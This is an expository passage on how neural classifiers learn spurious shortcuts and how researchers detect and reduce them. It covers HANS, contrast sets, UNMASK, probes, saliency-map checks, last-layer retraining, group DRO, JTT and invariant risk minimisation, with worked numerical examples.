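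Matching the damage is an improvement, but the result may instead have reversed because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both earlier operations. In a pilot comparison at one strength of each operation, before any matching, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. Blur also weakens outlines, so some of the loss attributed to texture may be due to shape. Hand-designed features may not capture the information that a trained network uses. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the operations, the models and the reference features.

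There is reasonably good evidence that standard ImageNet CNNs often follow texture when it conflicts with shape, though the original experiment probably overestimates how often. It is still unclear whether they rely more on texture or on shape in ordinary photographs, because the answer depends on how researchers remove each one.

### Testing classifiers of text

Researchers can control text more precisely, since they can rearrange words without leaving visible seams. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested classifiers that decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. They suspected that the classifiers relied on three shortcuts, each of which treats the hypothesis as true because of how its words appear in the premise:

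| What the shortcut looks for | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Every word is in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| The words form an unbroken sequence in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| The words form a complete grammatical unit in the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

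Following such rules would have helped the classifiers on their training data. In MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs, 2,158 examples supported the first shortcut and 261 contradicted it. The researchers therefore used sentence templates to build a test set called HANS, with 5,000 pairs for each shortcut where the shortcut gives the right answer and 5,000 where it gives the wrong one. They used only verbs that appeared in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the training data, so that errors were less likely to come from unfamiliar grammar.

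Four models trained on MNLI did well on its standard test. On HANS, their accuracy was nearly perfect when the shortcut gave the right answer but mostly below 10% when it gave the wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. BERT, a leading language model at the time, got 0% on pairs that swapped who did what to whom, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It reached 39% on another kind of pair in the same category, so it did not always follow the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects in other tasks, which suggests that the failure came from the training data and not only from the model's design.

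HANS tests for shortcuts that its designers already suspected. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) starts from ordinary test examples instead. Experts make small edits that usually change the correct label but preserve the original's style and other quirks. For instance, a classifier has to decide whether a statement criticising school uniforms supports or opposes a claim about them. Changing "worn" to "banned" in the claim reverses the correct answer while leaving almost every word in place. A classifier that merely associates criticism with "opposes" will get one of the two versions wrong.

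The edited versions of an example form a contrast set. Gardner and colleagues created contrast sets for ten datasets and found that model performance was up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. They also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get every example right in only 66% of four-example sets, so low consistency alone doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut.

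The edits in a contrast set typically change the correct label, unlike those in adversarial examples, which preserve it. A contrast set therefore mainly reveals when a classifier is too insensitive to a core feature. To test whether a classifier is too sensitive to a spurious feature, researchers need edits that remove that feature and preserve the correct label.

### How UNMASK finds and checks shortcuts

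Writing such edits by hand is slow, and someone has to suspect a shortcut first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both finding shortcuts, which it does in three stages, and writing the edits for text classifiers.

First, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might predict the label. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for "not" or "never" in the hypothesis. It produced 625 candidates from 5,000 MNLI examples. The system repaired faulty code and removed duplicates, which left 172. It then checked which patterns were associated with a label in one part of the data, repeated the check on another part, and kept the ten best.

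An association in the data does not prove that a classifier uses the pattern. The second stage therefore uses examples where the cue and the correct label disagree. For example, negation in the hypothesis is associated with the label "contradiction", so the system selects hypotheses that contain a negation but do not contradict the premise. The cue passes if the classifier wrongly answers "contradiction" more often on these examples than on examples without a negation. All ten cues passed for both BERT and its successor RoBERTa. However, sentences with negations may differ from other sentences in other ways that cause the errors.

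The third stage tests the cue directly. A language model makes a small edit that removes it and is meant to preserve the correct label. The code confirms that the cue has gone, and a second language model checks the label. If either check fails, the first model tries again with feedback. The system then measures how the edit changes the probability that the classifier gives to the label associated with the cue:

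Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

A cue counts as exploited if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. Nine of the ten cues met this standard for BERT and six for RoBERTa. These are five of them:

| Cue | Associated label | Average Δp | Edited pairs | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment (it follows) | −15.0 points | 106 | Both |
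| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | −11.1 points | 93 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.9 points | 421 | Both |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | −6.7 points | 75 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.4 points | 27 | Neither |

The last cue had the strongest association with its label in the data, with the odds of contradiction about ten times as high when it was present. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as an example of a correlation that a model does not exploit, but the evidence for this is weak. Its average effect was larger than that of the cue above it, which passed for BERT. With only 27 pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The three cues that affected BERT but not RoBERTa are better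 examples, because both models received the same edited texts. RoBERTa also does better on HANS, with 74.5% overall accuracy compared with about 52% for BERT.

As a check, the researchers applied the system to film reviews. Words such as "terrible" predicted the label well, but removing one while keeping the review negative changed BERT's output by less than one point on average. None of the 13 cues they could test counted as exploited. They expected this result, since such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. BERT may still have used these words, because other words in the review could convey the same opinion after one was removed.

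### Imperfect edits and missing cues

An edit meant to remove one feature can also change the correct label. When a person checked 50 of the edited sentence pairs, the original label was still correct for 45. In the worst case, BERT would have correctly lowered its probability for the original label from about 100% to zero on the other five. Those edits alone would then have reduced the average by ten points, as much as many of the measured effects. Most of the label changes were subtle, but a fall of seven or eight points may still partly reflect a correct response to a changed meaning. The system also removes several verified cues at once when they appear in the same text, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each measured fall as an upper limit on the effect of a single cue.

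The interpretation here also depends on which features ought to matter. On a collection of online comments, the system listed insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" as a spurious cue for toxicity, and removing them lowered BERT's estimated probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points. Most moderators would want a classifier to respond to insults, so this drop is a fault only if the edited comments are still toxic. The reviewer judged that the edits had preserved the label in 49 of the 50 comments checked. If that judgment is right, BERT often misses hostility that contains no obvious insult.

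A test can cover only the cues that a person or language model has proposed. UNMASK cannot consider a cue such as topic or writing style unless a short rule can identify it. In the online comments, it recovered cues for six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had labelled but missed those for men and women. Gardner and colleagues likewise note that contrast sets can prove that a classifier fails but cannot confirm that it is right on every similar input. Changing the input also cannot reveal features that a network detects but does not use. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) examined a network's internal activations and found more information about shape in its later layers than its answers reflected.

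## Features a network encodes but does not use

A network's activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer for a given input, can contain information that has no effect on its answers. Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds calculates one number that depends on the bird and another that depends on the background. If its last layer gives the bird number a weight near zero and the background number a large weight, the network encodes the bird but bases its answers on the background. Another network might give the same answers because it never learned to recognise birds. New weights in the last layer could repair the first network, but the second would need further training.

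### Linear probes and control tasks

To train a linear probe, researchers run labelled examples through a network, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a linear classifier that predicts some property of the input:

P(property | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

A linear probe predicts a property from a network's activations by computing linear scores and converting them to probabilities with a softmax function. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and biases, while the network stays frozen. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the property that a linear rule can extract. This is not evidence that the network uses the information, because the test does not involve the network's output.

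A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

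| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The probe with a hidden layer is barely better at the real task but much better at memorising random labels, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one scores higher. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points).

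*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but criticises the use of control tasks for this purpose. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the way to judge a probe's accuracy.

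Researchers also design controls for specific cues that a probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control.

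### Erasing a property from the activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations and observing the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on, by projecting the activations onto the space perpendicular to them.
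3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common value.
4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.

Removing any directions destroys some information, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
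|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy (guessing would give 59%), yet erasing this information did no harm. Erasing parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. Erasing grammatical relations reduced accuracy to 7.1%, but this is weaker evidence that BERT uses them than it appears, because it required removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions was almost as destructive.

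The finding about phrases applies only to the last layer, and BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the control did. Erasing a property can leave behind information about it that only a nonlinear rule could extract, and it can also remove other properties correlated with the target.

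### Refitting the last layer

If a network encodes the core feature but gives it too little weight, changing the weights should improve its answers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a method called deep feature reweighting. They trained a network by ERM, froze all but the last layer, and replaced that layer with a new linear classifier. They trained this classifier on a small part of the validation set with equal numbers from each group, so that the background no longer predicted the bird. In effect, the network's new output layer was a linear probe for the label.

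They compared the results with group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Spurious feature | ERM | After refitting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
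| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Refitting needs group labels only for the validation images, while group DRO also needs them for the training images. But refitting lowers average accuracy when the usual correlation still holds, from 98.1% to 94.2% on the Waterbirds training mix.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background, without refitting anything. A network trained on the standard data, in which 95% of birds appear on their usual background, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When every training bird had its usual background, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds when there was no misleading background.

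Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, refitted the last layer of trained networks to test whether group DRO learns better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, refitting raised the worst-group accuracy of an ERM network from 68.8% to 91.1%, while that of a group DRO network went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, group DRO and the simpler reweighting methods were at most 1–2 points better than ERM after refitting, so their advantage over ERM before refitting comes largely from the weights in the last layer.

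Results on Waterbirds overstate how much a network can learn from biased data, however, because the networks had already trained on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2% by refitting the last layer of a ResNet-50 that had trained only on ImageNet. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before refitting raised this only to 92.9%. A network that started from random parameters reached just 56% after refitting, so most of the ability to recognise birds came from ImageNet. On the other image datasets, training on the biased data improved the features more.

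### When the core feature is missing

Refitting can only use information that reaches the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, in which a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top was the spurious feature and the picture below it determined the label. When the top digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy before refitting was 0%. Refitting gave high accuracy if the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the top digit mismatched the label in 1% of training examples, refitting recovered most of the achievable accuracy even for cars and trucks.

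In the experiment where each digit went with two kinds of object, Du found that refitting raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.8%. Before refitting, the network already distinguished animals from vehicles 96.8% of the time. It lacked the information for finer distinctions, such as cat or dog, which the digits had made unnecessary in training.

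These results fit LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that a nearly perfect shortcut can suppress the signal. When the shortcut was weaker, their simulated network developed separate groups of units for the two features. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports a similar separation in networks trained on images. It also finds that refitting reduces the weights on the units for the spurious feature, which helps explain why refitting works.

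The separation can be incomplete. Many image networks compute each feature at every position in a grid and then average over the positions. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) finds that this averaging often mixes bird and background into a single number, which no last-layer weights can separate. It proposes replacing the averaging with a small layer that weights the positions, and retraining that layer together with the last one. On medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that refitting the last layer could help the worst group but left the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

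### What explanation maps show

Probing and refitting both require labels for a feature that someone has already thought of. Explanation maps, also called saliency maps, seem to avoid this by marking the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's answer. The simplest map uses the gradient of the class score S with respect to each pixel:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A large value means a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses gradients at the last convolutional layer and highlights larger regions.

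A saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed when the parameters became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. With some other methods, the map's positive and negative values changed but the outline of the object in the image remained visible, so a person could easily miss the difference.

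Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that a map will reveal a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in X-rays and dog photographs. For a classifier that estimates bone age from hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to the images of all children before puberty. The other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They confirmed that adding the planted feature to other images usually switched the classifier's answer to the associated class. They also trained normal classifiers for comparison.

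When an image contained the tag, the maps highlighted it both for the faulty classifiers and for normal classifiers that ignored it. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For gradient maps of dog photographs, the faulty classifier scored 0.71 and the normal one 0.76. When the images contained no tag, the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong. No method reliably revealed reliance on the blur.

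They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether a dog classifier was ready for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings for the faulty classifier:

| What participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient-based maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
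| Sensitivity to named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made participants more cautious, but only TCAV led them to reject the classifier, and only when they were also given a warning. TCAV measures how the output responds to a direction in the activations that represents a concept, such as "tag", so someone has to name the concept first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may be effective for unknown shortcuts.

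A shortcut with a fixed position is easier to find. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained to distinguish cars from cats, where every training image of a car had a small white square in the top-left corner. On test images with the square, the Grad-CAM map always peaked in that corner. On images without the square, it still peaked there 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a simpler saliency map. According to the textbook, such maps expose a shortcut "only if you know to check".

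### Searching for unknown shortcuts

A single saliency map may not show a shortcut even when the classifier often relies on it, so newer methods look for patterns across many explanations. An early one, Spectral Relevance Analysis, groups similar maps for a person to inspect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that it worked poorly when features were complex or group sizes were very unequal. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead tabulates how much each kind of object or region contributes, which revealed a shortcut that had little effect on accuracy. *UNBOX* (2026) uses only a classifier's output probabilities to search for text descriptions of images that strongly activate a class. These descriptions revealed the spurious correlations in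 Waterbirds and CelebA.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, turn explanations of sound classifiers into words:

1. Silence different parts of a recording, measure how the classifier's output changes, and keep the most important tenth of the recording.
2. Ask six audio-language models, which can describe sounds in words, what they hear in that part.
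3. Ask a language model to find concepts that recur across 30 recordings of a class but are absent from other classes.
4. Keep the concepts that appear in the results of at least three of the six audio models.

The test of the method used five classifiers trained on data in which one class always occurred with another sound. A classifier counted as having learned that sound as a shortcut if it did significantly worse on recordings without it. Recall here is the average of the classifier's accuracy on target recordings and its accuracy on other recordings.

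| Class and planted sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it | Shortcut learned? | Related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94% | 87% | Yes | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 90% | 77% | Yes | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 85% | 58% | Yes | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 89% | 71% | Yes | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 79% | 80% | No | None |

The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts and described the fourth only vaguely. It never named a planted sound for a classifier that had not learned to rely on it. However, for an applause classifier trained without laughter, it also listed "Beep", "Explosion" and "Crowd Noise". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "Explosion" to misheard applause and the other two to sounds in the recordings. An auditor who did not know which shortcuts to expect would have to investigate all three.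 Five planted pairs are too few to estimate reliably how often the method would miss a shortcut in practice.

For images, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare explanation maps from three networks. One is the network under audit. The other two train on data in which the label and a suspected attribute, such as the background, are roughly uncorrelated. One of these predicts the label and serves as a reference, and the other predicts the attribute. The researchers divide each map into a grid and rank the cells by importance, which gives lists u (audited), w (reference) and v (attribute). The shortcut score for an image is

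ρ = corr(r_u|w, r_v|w)

where r_u|w is the part of u that a linear regression on w cannot explain, and r_v|w is the same for v. A high score means that the audited network emphasises the same places as the attribute network, beyond what the reference explains.

An earlier version, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), produced one map per dataset. The new method groups images with similar maps, so it can find several patterns in the same dataset. In tests on five datasets, including Waterbirds and chest X-rays, the researchers used these groups' error rates to rank new images by risk. The riskiest fifth contained substantially more than a fifth of the errors.

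To check whether the maps identify regions that affect the answers, Achara and colleagues covered parts of the images. Covering regions linked to the label generally reduced accuracy more than covering random ones. Covering the shortcut regions had a weaker effect and did not consistently narrow the accuracy gaps between groups. They had more success inside the network, where they multiplied the activations at each location by

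γ = (1 − s)(1 + t)

Here s and t run from 0 to 1 and measure how strongly the location is linked to the shortcut and to the label, after removing the overlap between the two maps. This change generally reduced the gaps between groups without retraining.

The audit requires labels for the suspected attribute and enough examples to break the attribute's correlation with the class label. It can show where a suspected shortcut appears and which images it affects, but developers who never suspected the background would have no attribute network to compare with.

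## Training methods that aim at stable features

Refitting the last layer corrects a classifier after ordinary training. Other methods change the training itself so that the network relies less on spurious features. Most of them use information that ERM does not use, such as the group or environment of each example.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) is the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. Each training example needs a class label and a group label, such as "water bird on land". The method replaces ERM's average over all examples with the largest of the group averages:

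θ̂ = argmin_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. As with worst-group accuracy, this covers the least favourable mix of the groups.

An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group had the highest loss at each step, which was sometimes unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight q_g, with all the weights adding up to 1, and change the weights gradually. For an example from group g with loss ℓ, each step has two parts:

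1. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), then divide all the weights by their sum.
2. Update the network: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ.

The constants η_q and η_θ set the step sizes. Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25 and have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5. If η_q is 1 and each group has one update, the weights become 0.13, 0.13, 0.20 and 0.54. The last group now has the most influence on the network. If its loss falls below another group's, the other group's weight starts to catch up.

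The method did little for two of the three datasets until Sagawa and colleagues also used strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. They either raised the penalty on large parameters (from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds) or stopped training early. These are the worst-group accuracies on test data:

| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
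| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, the networks fitted almost every training example, including the rare ones, so the choice of objective mattered less, just as importance weights lost their effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiment. Strong regularisation forces a trade-off between the groups. With this regularisation on Waterbirds, ERM reached only 35.7% training accuracy in its worst group, while group DRO reached 97.5%.

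For small groups, accuracy can still be lower on new images than on training images. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant that developers tune, gives small groups more weight in training. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. After a wider search over settings, this reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MNLI it reached 64.8%, below ERM. Some groups are harder to fit than others, so sampling them equally does not equalize their losses.

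The main drawback of group DRO is that the training data needs group labels. For a classifier of toxic comments, someone would have to record every demographic group that each training comment mentions. The method also protects only against new mixes of the groups in the training data. If all the land backgrounds in training are forests, low loss on that group does not guarantee accuracy on desert backgrounds.

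### Finding the rare groups from a classifier's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method (JTT) that avoids labelling the groups in the training data:

1. Train a classifier by ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second classifier on a dataset that repeats those examples many times and includes the others once.

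A classifier that relies on the background will misclassify many water birds on land, so step 2 should find them. On Waterbirds, the misclassified examples included 87.5% of the training images of water birds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the misclassified examples but 1.2% of the training set. Replacing each misclassified image with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the benefit comes from the mix of groups rather than the particular images.

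| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. However, Liu and colleagues used group labels in the validation set to choose the length of the first training run and the number of repeats. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. With only 119 labelled validation images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.9%, but it was 76.0% with half as many. JTT removes the need for most group labels, but developers still have to know which groups to label.

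A related method minimises the average loss over the worst-fitted fraction of the training examples and updates that fraction at every step. It reached 75.9% on Waterbirds. The worst group's share of the selected examples rose and fell during training, so training never focused on that group for long. JTT also did worse, at 77.1%, when Liu and colleagues updated its list of misclassified examples every ten passes.

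Part of JTT's improvement comes from class balance and has little to do with backgrounds. Only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show water birds, so the first classifier also misclassifies some water birds on water. Removing these from the repeated examples lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points, even though their background matches their class. On CivilComments, balancing the numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments was enough to do about as well as group DRO. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) also lists class balancing among the methods that can help without group labels. It describes another method that trains a model on a small group-labeled sample to predict the groups, then runs group DRO with the predicted groups.

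Recent results on the older benchmarks are only slightly better than those of group DRO. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) freezes a network trained by ERM and adjusts the stored activations of some training examples. It chooses the adjustments so that a last layer trained on the adjusted activations does well on the validation images with the highest loss. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA, and it used group labels only to choose settings.

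The differences are larger on MetaShift, where the training images show cats on beds and sofas and dogs on benches and bikes, while the test images show both animals on shelves. Worst-group accuracy was 64.1% for ERM, 64.6% for JTT, 66.0% for group DRO and 77.2% for HSFM. But HSFM learned directly from the 81 labelled validation images, which all show animals on shelves, as the test images do. The small gains for JTT and group DRO suggest that rebalancing the training groups helps little when none of them includes the test environment.

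### One final classifier for every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a training method for classifiers that will be used in environments absent from training. Developers usually pool and shuffle data from different sources, which discards evidence about which correlations are stable. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the training environments separate. Developers need to know which environment each example comes from, but they don't have to identify the spurious feature.

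Suppose a network has two parts: Φ converts an input into features, and w is a final classifier that uses them. IRM looks for features on which a single w is the best possible classifier in every training environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ argmin_v Rₑ(v∘Φ) for every e

Here Rₑ is the risk in environment e, v is any alternative final classifier, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. If Φ includes a feature whose link to the label varies between environments, the best final classifier will usually vary too. This condition constrains the link between features and labels but allows the distribution of the features to differ between environments, unlike the matching methods for which Zhao and colleagues constructed their counterexample.

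Every constraint is a training problem in its own right, so the exact version is hard to solve. The practical version replaces the constraints with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Φ now produces the classifier's output directly, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If making the output slightly more or less confident would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there is nonzero and the classifier incurs a penalty.

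### Working through Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST. They divided handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so even a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green to match the final label with a probability that depended on the environment:

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
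|---|---|---|---|
| Use the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Use the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the pooled training data, so ERM produces a classifier that relies mainly on colour. Even a classifier that weighs both clues correctly for these data follows colour whenever the two conflict, as with the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

The IRM penalty can reverse this preference. Suppose the colour rule gives its answer a probability of 85%, which corresponds to an output of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. This probability is too high in the first environment and too low in the second. In an environment where the rule is right with probability p, the gradient is 1.73 × (0.85 − p), or +0.087 in the first environment and −0.087 in the second. The penalty is the sum of the squared gradients, 0.015. The digit rule gives its answer a probability of 75%, which is correct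 in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

| Rule | Sum of the two training losses | Penalty | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.845 | 0.015 | 0.86 | 2.35 |
| Digit | 1.125 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

The digit rule has the lower total when λ is above about 19. If colour were right 85% of the time in both training environments, the colour rule would incur no penalty and IRM would select it at any λ. The method therefore depends on the spurious correlation differing between training environments.

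Arjovsky and colleagues' trained networks behaved broadly as this calculation predicts:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can lose its advantage over empirical risk minimization (ERM) on variants of Colored MNIST. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used two colours for each label, split 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, while a classifier given only grey digits worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tested further variants, and IRM's practical penalty failed most clearly when colour, rather than the digit, was the stable feature.

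### Proofs that invariance can fail

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which some features have the same relationship to the label in every environment and d others have a relationship that varies. Within each class, every feature is normally distributed. They assumed unlimited data from each training environment, so any failure would come from the objective rather than a shortage of examples.

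If the input is a linear mixture of the features, IRM trained on more than d environments recovers the classifier that uses only the stable features, apart from some exceptional cases. With d or fewer environments, the lowest-loss solution also uses unstable features.

IRM can rely on unstable features when there are only two training hospitals. Suppose two features average 2 and 1 for patients with a disease in the first hospital, and 1 and 2 in the second. The averages for healthy patients are the same numbers with a minus sign, and the spread is the same everywhere. Neither feature has a stable link to the disease, but their sum averages 3 for ill patients in both hospitals. The best weight for the sum is therefore the same in both, so the sum satisfies IRM's constraint, and using it lowers the loss. In a third hospital where the averages for ill patients are −2 and −1, the sum indicates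 the wrong diagnosis.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that under some conditions a classifier can satisfy the constraint using only unstable features and still make fewer errors in the training environments than the best stable classifier.

For nonlinear networks, they constructed a classifier that uses only stable features in a region close to the training data and behaves like the ERM classifier outside it. So few training inputs fall outside this region that the IRM penalty is almost zero. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly every input falls outside it. If the unstable correlations also reverse strongly enough there, the classifier is wrong more than 97% of the time. Similar results hold for several alternatives to IRM.

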